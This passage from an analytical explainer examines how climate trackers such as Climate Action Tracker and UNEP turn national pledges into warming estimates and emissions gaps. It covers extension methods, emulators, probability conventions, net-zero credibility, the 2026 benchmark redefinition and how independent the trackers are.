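The case for this amplification is that climate policy tends to persist. A country that has built a grid around wind and solar power by 2035 is unlikely to go back to coal, and its next cuts will be cheaper. Trackers therefore treat a pledge as evidence of how hard a government is trying, and extend it by assuming the government keeps trying equally hard. The case against is that this requires decades of further cuts, which future governments would have to adopt and pay for. Readers could easily miss that the result depends on those later cuts when it is described as warming "if governments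 meet their targets".

Climate Action Tracker currently adds up its country results into five world regions, as described in *Global emissions and temperature*. To extend each region's emissions further into the future, it compares them with scenarios from the database behind the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, excluding those whose policy assumptions change over time. The extension starts in 2030 or 2050, depending on whether the scenario being assessed includes long-term targets. Climate Action Tracker then adds the regions together, along with emissions from shipping, aviation and deforestation.

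UNEP has also assumed that effort continues. For its 2016 and 2017 editions, it took scenarios with constant climate policy and fitted a smooth curve relating their emissions in 2030 to their warming in 2100. It could then use the curve to estimate the warming for any pledged emission total, as Jeffery and colleagues describe.

Gütschow and colleagues tested several extensions on one set of pledges, using the Climate Action Tracker's low and high estimates of emissions in 2030:

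| Assumption after 2030 | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Follow a fixed scenario with very strong cuts (RCP 2.6) | 1.9–2.0°C |
| Follow the existing scenarios closest to the pledges | 2.3–2.5°C |
| Keep the same position within the scenarios | 2.4–2.8°C |
| Hold emissions constant | 2.9–3.0°C |
| Continue the recent pace of change, then level off | 3.1–3.4°C |
| Follow a fixed scenario with very high emissions (RCP 8.5) | 3.9–4.1°C |

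The choice of extension changes the warming estimate by about 2°C, while the difference between the low and high estimates of the pledges changes it by 0.4°C at most. The lowest and highest warming estimates both come from attaching a fixed scenario to the pledges regardless of what they contain, which the paper rightly treats as a poor method. The scenario behind the highest estimate is also outdated. In the new set that climate modelling centres will use, described in Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the highest scenario reaches only 3.3°C in 2100.

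The paper favours the constant-position method, which its four authors developed and the Climate Action Tracker had used since 2015. Two of them worked at Climate Analytics, one of the tracker's parent organisations. The authors judged each method partly by how well it reproduced the scenario literature, a test that favours a method built from that literature. But they also reported that changing the year in which they aligned the scenarios with historical emissions moved the results by up to 0.3°C, and warned that an analyst could choose parameters for political reasons to get an especially high or low figure.

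Of the 492 scenarios that Jeffery and colleagues examined from the database, 192 stayed below 2°C, but only 45 ended between 2.5 and 3.5°C, roughly where most estimates for the pledges fell. Modellers had mostly studied how to limit warming or what would happen without any climate policy, and had given much less attention to partial action. Sixty of the scenarios had 2030 emissions within the pledges' range, and their median warming in 2100 ran from 1.74 to 3.55°C. The Climate Action Tracker moved to the newer database in October 2022, but any constant-position method still depends on which futures modellers have chosen to simulate.

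### The dispute of 2015

These choices became the subject of a public argument before the Paris conference. In October 2015, the Climate Action Tracker estimated that the pledges would lead to 2.7°C of warming by 2100. The same month, Climate Interactive (2015), a US research organisation working with a group at MIT, published an estimate of 3.5°C. Both figures were medians, and both teams assessed nearly the same pledges.

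Christiana Figueres, then head of the UN climate secretariat, cited a warming estimate of 2.7°C. The secretariat's synthesis report had no temperature estimate, but its press release included that number, according to CDKN's *Why are there such different estimates of the global warming* (2015). A post on the blog Climate Code Red (2015) objected that warming would reach 3.5°C if countries met their pledges and went no further. Its writer thought the pledges had given the world "another five to 10 years" close to a 2°C path.

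The Climate Action Tracker published a comparison of the two estimates. Most of the 0.8°C difference between them came from the years after 2030. The teams' emission totals for 2030 were only 2 GtCO2e apart. Their totals for 2020 differed more, at 52 GtCO2e for the tracker and 59 for Climate Interactive, but this accounted for only a small part of the temperature difference. The climate science was consistent between the teams and accounted for none of it.

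Climate Interactive assumed that developed countries would make no further reductions and developing countries would take no further action. In its projection, US and EU emissions therefore stayed at their 2030 levels while emissions in many poorer countries kept growing. The Climate Action Tracker assumed continued effort. Its 2.7°C estimate also included mid-century targets from countries that had them, according to its December update (Climate Action Tracker, 2015). The US, the EU and Japan all had such targets, so this lower estimate reflected more than the pledges for 2025 and 2030.

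In its defence, the tracker argued that under Climate Interactive's rule, warming would pass 2°C even if the pledges for the 2020s were fully in line with a 2°C pathway. That is a strong objection to grading the pledges by the 3.5°C figure, but Climate Interactive labelled the figure as a warning about what happens if countries go no further than their pledges, and the objection is weak against that use. Climate Interactive also published scenarios with more action after 2030, which reached 2.4 and 2.8°C. Most of the disagreement came from different assumptions about later decades.

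Climate Interactive's 90 per cent range of 2.0–4.6°C includes 2.7°C, but this does not reconcile the two estimates. The range describes how the climate might respond to one emission path, and the teams disagreed about which path to use.

UNEP's 2015 report put warming at 3.5°C under the unconditional pledges and about 3°C with the conditional ones included. The 3.5°C figure is not directly comparable with Climate Interactive's estimate, though it seems to support it, because UNEP reported a temperature that warming had a 66 per cent chance of staying below, while Climate Interactive reported a median. As a median, UNEP's 3.5°C is about 3.2°C.

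### From an emission path to a range of temperatures

The most detailed climate models divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and can take weeks on a supercomputer to simulate a century. An emulator reduces such a model to a small set of equations that a computer can solve in seconds or less. It uses emissions to calculate concentrations in the air, then the extra heat trapped, and then the warming of the surface and oceans.

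MAGICC and FaIR are widely used emulators, and the IPCC used both in its Sixth Assessment Report. The Climate Action Tracker uses MAGICC, which has been used in climate research for thirty years, according to its developers' company, Climate Resource.

An emulator needs emissions of each gas separately, but the extension supplies a single total in GtCO2e. The tracker's analysts estimate the split from the mix of gases in scenarios with similar totals. The split matters because two paths with the same total can warm the planet differently if one has more methane.

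Next, the analysts run the emulator many times on the same emissions, varying how sensitive the planet is to carbon dioxide, how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, and how strongly air pollution cools the planet. The settings must be consistent with observations and with the detailed models.

The IPCC's best estimate is that 1,000 GtCO2 causes 0.45°C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. In the worked example, if emissions stay at 36 GtCO2 a year after 2035, warming in 2100 could therefore be about 2.2 to 3.1°C. That spread is about as large as the difference in warming between holding emissions constant and cutting them to zero by 2070.

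Published uncertainty ranges mostly cover uncertainty about the climate. Jeffery and colleagues point out that the probabilities leave out politics, including the chance that the assumption about later decades is wrong. This omission is understandable, because nobody knows how to put a sound probability on the policies of 2070, but it makes the ranges look more complete than they are.

### Which temperature to report

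If an analyst runs the emulator 600 times and sorts the results from coolest to warmest, the median has 300 runs on either side. A more cautious analyst might report the 396th result instead, because 66 per cent of the runs are no warmer. The IPCC calls an outcome with at least a 66 per cent probability "likely".

The Climate Action Tracker's headline figure is its median warming estimate, while UNEP's is the temperature that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below. In MAGICC, the 66 per cent figure is about 1.1 times the median, according to Jeffery and colleagues. The tracker's current results for the 2030 and 2035 targets fit this ratio well, with a median of 2.6°C and a 66 per cent figure of 2.8°C. There is also a 10 per cent chance of 3.5°C or more, which neither headline figure shows.

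UNEP and the Climate Action Tracker both published 2.6°C for the pledges in autumn 2026, but they were reporting different quantities, so the match is partly a coincidence. On the tracker's convention, UNEP's number would be about 2.4°C. The difference is easy to miss in press coverage. Al-Monitor, for instance, wrote that the pledges put the world "on course for 2.6C", which most readers would take as a central estimate.

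UNEP published two different estimates of warming under current policies within weeks of each other. Its September 2026 report on overshoot put warming by 2100 at 2.6°C, according to Argus Media, and its Emissions Gap Report the next month put it at 2.8°C. The most likely explanation is that the September figure is a median, since 2.6 × 1.1 is almost 2.9, but different models or data could also account for the gap.

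The Paris Agreement specifies no probability, so neither convention is official. A median suits a forecast, but it seems too lenient for checking a safety limit, because there is a 50% chance that warming will exceed it. WRI argued in 2015 that more studies should report higher probabilities for this reason. Trackers could easily address the problem by publishing both numbers, as the Climate Action Tracker does for some scenarios on its thermometer page, and by stating the probability beside the headline figure.

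Analysts also have to choose whether to report warming in 2100 or peak warming. Under current policies, the world would still be emitting large amounts in 2100 and temperatures would keep rising, so the 2100 figure understates the peak. Few scenarios extend past 2100, so that peak is hard to estimate.

When emissions fall to zero earlier, warming peaks before 2100. If people then remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, warming in 2100 can be well below the peak. For example, UNEP's summary of its new 1.5°C pathway, reposted by Desdemona Despair, gives a 66 per cent chance of limiting the peak to 1.7–1.8°C but only around a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. By the 1.1 rule, the pathway would have a 66 per cent chance of keeping warming in 2100 to about 1.65°C. Calling it a 1.5°C pathway is defensible only if around a 50 per cent chance is good enough.

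### The estimates at the end of 2026

Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) distinguishes four scenarios. The first follows current policies, and the second adds 2030 and 2035 targets. The third, "Pledges & targets", adds long-term targets that governments have submitted or made binding. The fourth, the optimistic scenario, assumes governments meet everything they have announced, including net-zero targets without legal force.

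UNEP's comparable results are 2.6°C for the pledges, 2.8°C for current policies, and 2.1°C if governments meet all their pledges and net-zero targets. The last two figures come from Rogelj (2026). In the table below, "about" marks figures converted from the median using the approximate ratio of 1.1.

| Scenario | Climate Action Tracker, median | Climate Action Tracker, range | Climate Action Tracker, 66% chance of staying below | UNEP, 66% chance of staying below |
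|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.7°C | 2.2–3.4°C | about 3.0°C | 2.8°C |
| 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C | 2.1–3.2°C | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| With submitted and binding long-term targets | 2.1°C | 1.7–2.6°C | about 2.3°C | – |
| All announced targets, including net zero | 1.9°C | 1.5–2.4°C | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

Warming could fall outside the tracker's ranges. In the scenario with binding long-term targets, the range starts at 1.7°C, and the tracker gives a 16 per cent chance that warming stays below that. If the other ranges work the same way, warming would fall outside them about one time in three, even if the emission path were exactly right.

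At the same probability, the Climate Action Tracker's warming estimates are about 0.2°C higher than UNEP's for current policies and for the pledges, and the two match in the optimistic case. Differences in emission data are unlikely to explain much of this gap, because UNEP draws on the tracker's data from a year earlier. A more plausible cause is how each group extends emissions into later decades, which matters a great deal for pledges that end in 2035 and much less when net-zero targets already set the later path.

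Other groups reach similar estimates. Climate Resource gives 2.5–2.9°C for current policies, 2.3–2.6°C if emissions continue to reflect the 2035 pledges in later decades, and 1.8–2.2°C if governments also meet their long-term targets. The consultancy Rhodium Group's "middle-of-the-road" estimate is about 2.7°C, according to Inside Climate News' *Post-COP 30 Modeling Shows World Is Far Off Track for Climate Goals*. In the new scenarios for climate modelling centres, the one that resembles present policies reaches 2.9°C.

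These groups share emulators, scenario databases and often the assumption of continued effort, so the same error could affect several of their estimates at once. But warming under current policies would end up well above 2°C in all of their estimates.

The UN climate secretariat gave no warming estimate in 2025. Apart from diplomacy, it has reason to be cautious because an estimate would require it to assume what its member governments will do after their pledges expire.

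### How far net-zero promises should count

The Climate Action Tracker's optimistic scenario has 0.8°C less warming than current policies. Targets for 2030 and 2035 account for only 0.1°C of that difference. Long-term targets that governments have submitted or made binding account for 0.5°C, and those they have only announced account for the remaining 0.2°C. Almost all of the difference therefore depends on targets due around the middle of the century or later.

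Taken at face value, these pledges would nearly meet the "well below 2°C" part of the Paris temperature goal. Meinshausen, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Realization of Paris Agreement pledges may limit warming just below 2 °C*, found that peak warming could stay at 1.9–2.0°C if governments carried out all their pledges in full and on time. The estimate depends heavily on that condition. A leader who announces net zero for 2060 gets the credit now and leaves most of the cost to successors, and no large emitter has yet reached the deadline for such a target.

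Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues (2023) examined that condition in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*. They graded targets on whether they were legally binding, whether a credible plan supported them, and whether current policies already put emissions on a downward path. About nine in ten targets inspired little confidence. When only the credible targets were counted, estimated warming was well above 2°C.

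The Climate Action Tracker's distinction between binding and announced targets is a simpler version of this test. Legal status alone is a fairly lenient criterion, because a parliament can repeal a law and a government can miss a legal target with little penalty. The tracker warns that long-term targets risk becoming "empty promises" unless governments adopt credible policies and act on them immediately.

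A country can quickly abandon its climate promises after an election. In 2025, after the United States decided to leave the Paris Agreement, the Climate Action Tracker removed the country's pledge and net-zero target from its calculations. This added 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming in the scenario with long-term targets, which is more than half the reduction that all countries' 2030 and 2035 targets now provide.

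Ignoring long-term targets altogether would also be a mistake. They can guide investments in power stations and steelworks that last for decades, and courts and voters can hold governments to them. More recent modelling also suggests that they could substantially limit warming. *Climate policy implications for global emission pathways* (2024) compared results from several models and found median warming of 1.4–1.7°C in 2100 if countries reached net zero earlier than planned. This finding shows what stronger targets could achieve, but it doesn't indicate whether governments will meet their existing ones.

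Warming is nearly proportional to cumulative emissions, so a reader can apply a discount directly to the warming estimates. Someone who expects governments to deliver half of the additional cuts implied by their long-term targets would estimate about 2.25°C, halfway between 2.6 and 1.9°C. There is no agreed way to choose the discount, so the trackers are right to publish separate scenarios instead of a single number that includes a guess about credibility. The 2.6°C figure is the better guide to what governments are doing now, since the 1.9°C figure depends on cuts that most of them have barely begun to plan.

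Near-term targets offer one way to test net-zero pledges before 2050. Six of the fourteen G20 pledges that PBL examined were not in line with a straight path to the country's own net-zero target. A country that falls behind this path has to cut faster later. In the worked example, emissions fall by 0.6 GtCO2 a year between 2025 and 2035, but reaching zero in 2070 would require cuts of just over 1 GtCO2 a year after 2035. Governments would have to increase the pace of cuts by about 70 per cent as soon as the present pledges expired, and maintain it for 35 years.

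## The emissions gap and why the figures change from year to year

A warming estimate for 2100 gives governments little idea of how far off course emissions will be in 2035. The emissions gap measures this in tonnes, by subtraction:

Emissions gap in 2035 = 2035 emissions if governments meet their pledges − 2035 emissions on the benchmark pathway

According to the UNEP summary that Desdemona Despair reposted, emissions in 2035 could be as low as 49.6 GtCO2e if governments meet all their pledges. UNEP's 1.5°C benchmark requires a cut of 45 per cent from 2025 levels, to 32.1 GtCO2e. The difference is 17.5 GtCO2e, but UNEP's published gap is 16. For 2°C, the required cut is 24 per cent, which gives a gap of about 5 GtCO2e, compared with a published 6. The figures probably differ because UNEP takes medians over many scenarios, and a median percentage need not match a median tonnage. A change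 of 1 GtCO2e in the gap from one year to the next means very little.

The pledge total can move the gap by much more than that. Like the Climate Action Tracker, PBL replaces targets that are weaker than current policies, including the targets of China, India and Russia. If it didn't, its estimate of emissions under the unconditional pledges would be 6.0–6.8 GtCO2e higher, and so would its gap.

The size of the gap also depends on the year chosen. On the benchmarks that PBL took from the IPCC's scenario database, the 1.5°C gap is 6 GtCO2e larger in 2035 than in 2030, because the benchmark falls faster than pledged emissions do.

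### Choosing the benchmark pathway

Economic models produce hundreds of scenarios for how the world might cut emissions. Analysts keep the scenarios that meet a temperature limit with a chosen probability, and usually take their median emissions as the benchmark. PBL requires a more than 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but a more than 67 per cent chance for 2°C.

Analysts also decide how much overshoot to allow and when strong action begins. The two decisions depend on each other. Suppose that at the start of 2020 the world was emitting 42 GtCO2 a year and could emit another 500 GtCO2 (the IPCC's central estimate) before reaching 1.5°C. If emissions had fallen in a straight line from 2020, they could have reached zero in late 2043 without exceeding that budget. On that path, they would have been 15.5 GtCO2 in 2035.

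Now suppose emissions stay at 42 GtCO2 a year until 2025. Only 290 GtCO2 of the budget is left, so emissions must reach zero by late 2038, and the delay makes the 2035 benchmark stricter, lowering it to 11.6 GtCO2. But an analyst may reasonably judge that the world economy couldn't cut emissions that fast, and move the date for reaching zero to 2050. That raises the 2035 benchmark to 25.2 GtCO2. The world then exceeds its budget by 235 GtCO2, which adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, and later generations have to remove that carbon dioxide from the air to get back to 1.5°C.

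So delay tightens the benchmark if analysts hold on to the temperature limit, and loosens it if they allow more overshoot.

Modeled pathways need a cap on carbon removal, because modelers can reach almost any temperature in 2100 by assuming that enough carbon dioxide is removed late in the century. UNEP's new 1.5°C pathway relies on removing and permanently storing roughly 320 GtCO2 by 2100, equal to about eight years of current emissions. UNEP describes the world's ability to do this as uncertain.

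The modellers also set other limits, which Rogelj calls guardrails. In the near term, they let hydropower, nuclear, wind, solar and underground carbon dioxide storage grow only in line with current trends and planned projects. Sustainability limits cover biodiversity, food security, carbon dioxide storage and demand for bioenergy.

A cap on removals widens the gap because it forces earlier emission cuts, while a cap on how fast countries can build clean power narrows it by ruling out the fastest early cuts. Feasibility is hard to judge from current trends. UNEP notes in the same summary that solar and wind have continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, so a limit based on today's project pipeline could be too cautious.

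Even after this filtering, the remaining scenarios differ widely. UNEP's 45 per cent cut by 2035 is the middle of a range from 30 to 60 per cent. Measured against pledged emissions of 49.6 GtCO2e, that range gives a gap of 9 to 26 GtCO2e, compared with the single headline figure of 16. For 2°C the range runs from 9 to 51 per cent, and the pledges already satisfy the scenarios with the smallest cuts, though those scenarios presumably need much steeper cuts later.

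### The 2026 redefinition

Until 2025, UNEP's 1.5°C benchmark came from scenarios used in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report. In those scenarios, warming exceeds 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C, if at all, and strong emissions cuts begin in 2020. Actual emissions were instead higher in 2025 than in 2019.

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) kept the old benchmark of a 55 per cent cut from 2019 levels by 2035 but also presented a scenario called "rapid mitigation action from 2025". That scenario required a 46 per cent cut by 2035 and limited overshoot to about 0.3°C.

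In October 2026 UNEP replaced the old pathway with what it calls the lowest 1.5°C overshoot scenario. In this scenario, emissions cuts start in 2025, and warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before returning to about 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around 2050, about when temperatures peak. The scenario data came from the IIASA-led Scenario Compass Initiative, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026).

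The 2035 gap with conditional pledges is 16 GtCO2e on the new benchmark, but would have been 25 GtCO2e on the old one. UNEP also updated its 2°C benchmark to start in 2025, which lowered the 2°C gap too.

PBL had made the same comparison four months earlier. It compared the unconditional pledges with scenarios in the IPCC database, then with newer scenarios from the IMAGE model, in which cuts start in 2025. PBL judged that starting cuts then made 1.5°C with limited overshoot infeasible, so its newer 1.5°C scenario has high overshoot.

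| Benchmark for 2035 | Cuts start in | Required cut by 2035 | Gap in GtCO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 1.5°C, old | 2020 | 55% below 2019 | 25 (conditional pledges) |
| UNEP, 1.5°C, new | 2025 | 45% below 2025 | 16 (conditional pledges) |
| UNEP, 2°C, new | 2025 | 24% below 2025 | 6 (conditional pledges) |
| PBL, 1.5°C, IPCC database | 2020 | 59% below 2019 | 28–29 (unconditional pledges) |
| PBL, 1.5°C, IMAGE | 2025 | 37% below 2019 | 16 (unconditional pledges) |
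| PBL, 2°C, IPCC database | 2020 | 33% below 2019 | 14–15 (unconditional pledges) |
| PBL, 2°C, IMAGE | 2025 | 25% below 2019 | 10 (unconditional pledges) |

Both groups arrive at 16 GtCO2e for 1.5°C, but PBL's figure is for unconditional pledges. With conditional ones it would be about 14.5.

Rogelj, a lead author of UNEP's 2026 report, warned readers not to take the smaller gap as a sign of progress. He wrote that the gap shrank because the benchmark got worse, with the new pathways peaking at 1.7–1.8°C instead of 1.6°C.

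UNEP's 2025 percentages, a pledged cut of 15 per cent against a required 55 per cent, imply a gap of about 22 GtCO2e. Without the American pledge, the pledged cut falls to 11 per cent, according to Carbon Brief, which implies a gap of 24 to 25 GtCO2e. The 2026 gap on the old benchmark is 25 GtCO2e. A year of new pledges therefore made almost no difference, and the whole drop to 16 GtCO2e comes from the new benchmark.

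The effect on the 2030 gap is even larger. In 2025 UNEP put that gap at 20 GtCO2e for unconditional pledges and about 18 GtCO2e for conditional ones. The new pathway requires a cut of only 18 per cent by 2030, and the pledges would deliver 5–8 per cent, which leaves a gap of roughly 6–8 GtCO2e. Almost none of this decrease came from government action.

The Climate Action Tracker made a similar change in November 2026, replacing its "Paris-compatible" pathways with "Paris-aligned" ones. Warming in the new pathways peaks at around 1.7°C in the 2040s. The Climate Action Tracker estimates that the world would have to cut emissions by around 4 per cent a year through 2030 and 7 per cent a year in the first half of the 2030s to follow them. Compounded from 2025, those rates give cuts of 18 per cent by 2030 and 43 per cent by 2035, close to UNEP's 18 and 45 per cent.

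The two benchmarks differ more in what they require later. UNEP accepts about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, while the Climate Action Tracker wants warming below 1.5°C, ideally at 1.2–1.3°C, and still falling. Climate Analytics had complained in September that UNEP's separate report on overshoot sidelined analyses showing that such a return is possible.

### Whether to move a benchmark the world has missed

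The case for updating the benchmark is practical. To reach the old one from 2025 levels, the world would have to cut emissions by about 8 per cent a year for ten years. By comparison, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels fell by about 5 per cent in 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown. A finance ministry or a grid operator can't plan around a pathway that required cuts in 2021, and a gap measured from that pathway includes cuts that governments failed to make years ago as well as those they can still make.

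An outdated benchmark can also lead people to abandon the 1.5°C goal, if the only pathway it offers is impossible. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, told journalists that 1.5°C is still the goal but that the world now has to approach it "from above", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The Paris Agreement sets no deadline for the goal, so governments can still aim for a pathway that returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

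The case against updating the benchmark is that it rewards delay. The redefinition reduced the gap by 9 GtCO2e, while full implementation of every pledge would cut emissions by at most 8.8 GtCO2e between 2025 and 2035. Missing the old benchmark therefore lowered the headline figure by about as much as keeping every pledge would. A minister who wants to look good can truthfully cite the fall from 25 to 16 GtCO2e.

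Updating also moves part of the burden to people who had no say in it. Much of the 320 GtCO2 of removals would fall in the second half of the century, and if the technology removes less than expected, the overshoot becomes permanent. Higher peak warming also does damage that later cooling won't undo. UNEP's 2025 report called it "highly unlikely" that all the hazards would reverse in proportion as temperatures fell.

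There is no obvious point at which to stop replacing pathways that have gone out of reach. UNEP warns that the new one will also be lost without stringent action from 2025, but it published this warning in October 2026, when almost two years had passed and emissions had barely changed. If 2026 emissions match those of 2025, reaching the 2035 benchmark will take cuts of about 6.4 per cent a year instead of the 5.7 per cent UNEP calculated. After a few more years like this, analysts will face the same choice again.

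On balance, UNEP was right to update its benchmark, but only because it kept the old one visible. The chart in its summary shows the 2025 pathway as a hatched band and gives that pathway's gap of 25 GtCO2e beside the new gap. Future editions should keep doing this and print each benchmark's peak warming next to its gap. It is also harder to make the required pace of cuts look better by changing the benchmark. UNEP calculates that the previous benchmark needed average cuts of 5.0 per cent a year from 2019 to 2030, so the update raised the required pace even though it narrowed the gap. The pledges would deliver cuts of between 1.2 and 1.6 per cent a year.

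### What moved the warming estimates

UNEP's estimates of warming under the pledges have also changed, from 2.6–2.8°C in 2024 to 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 and 2.6°C in 2026. Most of the change has causes other than progress in one year and a setback in the next.

UNEP's warming estimate fell by 0.3°C in 2025. UNEP attributed two thirds of the drop to new pledges and updated policy projections, and the rest to changes in method. It still counted the US pledge because the US withdrawal had not yet taken legal effect, but it warned that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the drop. Without the method changes and the US pledge, the estimate would have fallen by only about 0.1°C.

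The estimate rose again in 2026. UNEP attributed the rise to the formal US withdrawal and revised estimates of historical emissions, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). IIASA adds that the new pledges made a negligible difference.

The size of the rise is less clear, because UNEP replaced a range with a single figure. The low end of the 2025 range assumed that governments would meet both their conditional and unconditional pledges, and the high end assumed only the unconditional ones. ABC News puts the rise at about 0.1°C, which fits a comparison with the high end. The rise would be 0.3°C if measured from the low end. Anne Olhoff, a lead author on the UNEP report, put the American share at 0.1°C.

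UNEP's own explanation for the worse projections seems safer than that of Rogelj, who mainly blames policy roll-backs in the United States. Rogelj's explanation does not fit UNEP's figures very well, because weaker policies should first raise the current-policies projection, which stayed at 2.8°C. The 2025 edition had also already included the roll-backs announced by that September. Better policies elsewhere could, however, have offset the effect of the roll-backs.

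Revisions to estimates of past emissions can raise a warming forecast by changing its starting point. As a rough check, suppose emissions turn out to be 0.9 GtCO2e a year higher than analysts had thought and stay that much higher until 2100. Over 75 years, the extra emissions would total about 68 GtCO2e, which would add only about 0.03°C even if all of it were carbon dioxide. A larger effect would have to come through the extension, where a higher starting point can look like weaker effort and raise projected emissions for the rest of the century.

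The Climate Action Tracker's estimates have moved less, again mostly for technical reasons. In 2025 its estimate of warming under current policies fell from 2.7 to 2.6°C, which it attributed largely to a better method for extending its projection of China's emissions to 2100. In 2026 the estimate rose back to 2.7°C, mostly because of revised data and projections.

| Estimate | Editions | Change | Main causes given |
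|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, pledges | 2024 to 2025 | 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C | New pledges and policy projections (0.2°C), method (0.1°C) |
| UNEP, pledges | 2025 to 2026 | 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C | US withdrawal (about 0.1°C), revised historical emissions |
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 2024 to 2025 | 2.7°C to 2.6°C | Method for China |
| Climate Action Tracker, current policies | 2025 to 2026 | 2.6°C to 2.7°C | Historical data, refined policy projections |
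| Climate Action Tracker, 2030 and 2035 targets | 2024 to 2026 | 2.6°C throughout | – |
| Climate Action Tracker, with binding long-term targets | 2024 to 2025 | 2.1°C to 2.2°C | US withdrawal (0.06–0.07°C) |

Rounding exaggerates some of these steps. An estimate that goes from 2.54 to 2.56°C appears as a rise of 0.1°C. The uncertainty about the climate is also far larger than the revisions. Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* (2025) gives a range of 2.1–3.3°C for current policies.

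The tracker's accounts of past years also differ slightly. Its 2025 press release describes the fall from 2.7 to 2.6°C, while its 2026 update gives 2.6°C as the level from 2021 to 2024. Perhaps the team recalculated the earlier figures. Either way, a change of 0.1°C in a single year is not evidence that governments did better or worse.

In 2015, the Climate Action Tracker estimated that current policies would lead to 3.6°C of warming, almost 1°C more than it estimates now. Changes in method surely account for part of the drop, but revisions as small as the recent ones would have to lower the estimate year after year to explain all of it.

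### The American withdrawal in the figures

The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement affected two trackers' estimates in different years. The Climate Action Tracker removed the US targets in its 2025 update, while UNEP waited until the withdrawal took legal effect. Their estimates were therefore not directly comparable in late 2025, because only UNEP's still included the US pledge.

Leaving the treaty did not immediately change the United States' emissions, but analysts replaced its pledge, which nobody expected it to keep, with a projection of what it will probably do. The rise in 2026 is partly a correction of earlier estimates that were too optimistic.

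The withdrawal also affects the implementation gap, which is the difference between emissions under current policies and emissions under the pledges. In 2025 UNEP put this gap at 5 GtCO2e in 2030 for unconditional pledges and 7 GtCO2e for conditional ones, and expected both figures to fall by around 2 GtCO2e once the United States had left. The emissions gap would grow by the same amount. Both changes would occur because the calculations would no longer include the cuts the United States had pledged.

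### How much the trackers' agreement is worth

The trackers share more people and data than NewClimate Institute's long-standing work for UNEP would suggest.

Louise Jeffery of that institute co-led a chapter of UNEP's 2026 report with colleagues from IIASA and WRI. Neil Grant of Climate Analytics, the Climate Action Tracker's other parent organisation, was an author of an earlier edition, according to ABC News' *World on pace for significantly more warming without immediate climate action*. ABC News quoted Bill Hare, the head of Climate Analytics, as an outside expert on the 2026 report, and he found the science sound. Hare did not help write the report, but UNEP had used the Climate Action Tracker's data.

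The national projections overlap too. NewClimate Institute, PBL and IIASA jointly estimate emissions under current policies for 25 large economies in PBL's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets* (2025). PBL used those projections in its own 2026 assessment of the pledges. For past emissions, that assessment used a dataset whose development was led by Johannes Gütschow, who also helped develop the extension method the Climate Action Tracker uses.

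There are innocent reasons for this. Few people know how to convert a hundred pledges into tonnes of emissions, and it would be wasteful for each group to build its own database of Indonesian coal plants.

But agreement counts for less when estimates share errors, and a standard formula gives a sense of how much less. If several estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the errors are correlated to the same degree, then:

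Equivalent number of independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of estimates and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. If r is 0.8, two estimates are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones and five to about 1.2, so adding more groups that use the same inputs hardly helps. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for the trackers.

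The trackers' independence from one another also varies from one step to the next. UNEP used the climate emulator FaIR in 2025, while the Climate Action Tracker uses MAGICC, so their agreement on how the climate responds gives some support to the result, although developers tune both emulators to much of the same evidence. Climate Resource (2026) projected warming of "just below 2°C" if governments meet their near-term and net-zero targets, close to the Climate Action Tracker's optimistic 1.9°C. But Climate Resource's staff develop MAGICC, so the match is a weak test of the emulator.

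The Climate Action Tracker notes that its figure for the American withdrawal, 0.06–0.07°C, is in line with UNEP's 2026 figure, but UNEP used the tracker's own data, so the agreement adds little independent support. UNEP's estimate of about 0.1°C from early November 2025 is somewhat better support, because UNEP published it nine days before the tracker's update that year.

The trackers' agreement is more convincing on how little the pledges reduce warming than on the level of warming. When UNEP or the Climate Action Tracker compares pledges with current policies, it uses the same history, extension method and emulator for both, so many errors largely cancel. In 2026 the pledges lowered projected warming by 0.2°C in UNEP's results and by 0.1°C in the Climate Action Tracker's. An error in the shared emissions data could easily shift both groups' 2.6°C estimates, but it would have to affect the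 pledges and the policies very differently to make either reduction large.

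## How the Climate Action Tracker rates a single country

The Climate Action Tracker rates individual countries to show which governments are doing too little, which a global warming estimate can't show. It measures each country against two standards: the path its emissions would follow if the world cut emissions wherever that cost least, and its fair share of the global effort. The two standards can differ widely. The UK would meet the least-cost standard for 2030 by emitting 241 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent that year, but it would need emissions below zero to improve its fair-share rating.

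### What the tracker rates

Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* bases a country's overall rating on four separate ratings. The first covers current policies, based on the emissions the tracker projects they would lead to. The second covers what the government has promised to do on its own territory, including conditional promises if the country could expect foreign support. The third covers what the government has promised to do with its own resources, at home or abroad. The fourth covers the money that developed countries provide for cutting emissions elsewhere.

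The tracker also assesses net-zero targets, but they don't affect the overall rating because it considers near-term action decisive. The rating excludes land use too, since a forest can absorb carbon one year and burn the next, but the tracker flags countries where land use matters a lot.

| Rating | Warming if all countries took the same approach |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Within the 1.5°C limit |
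| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2–3°C |
| Highly insufficient | 3–4°C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

These temperatures apply only to the ratings of policies and targets. The overall rating has no temperature because it combines several elements. The climate finance rating has none either.

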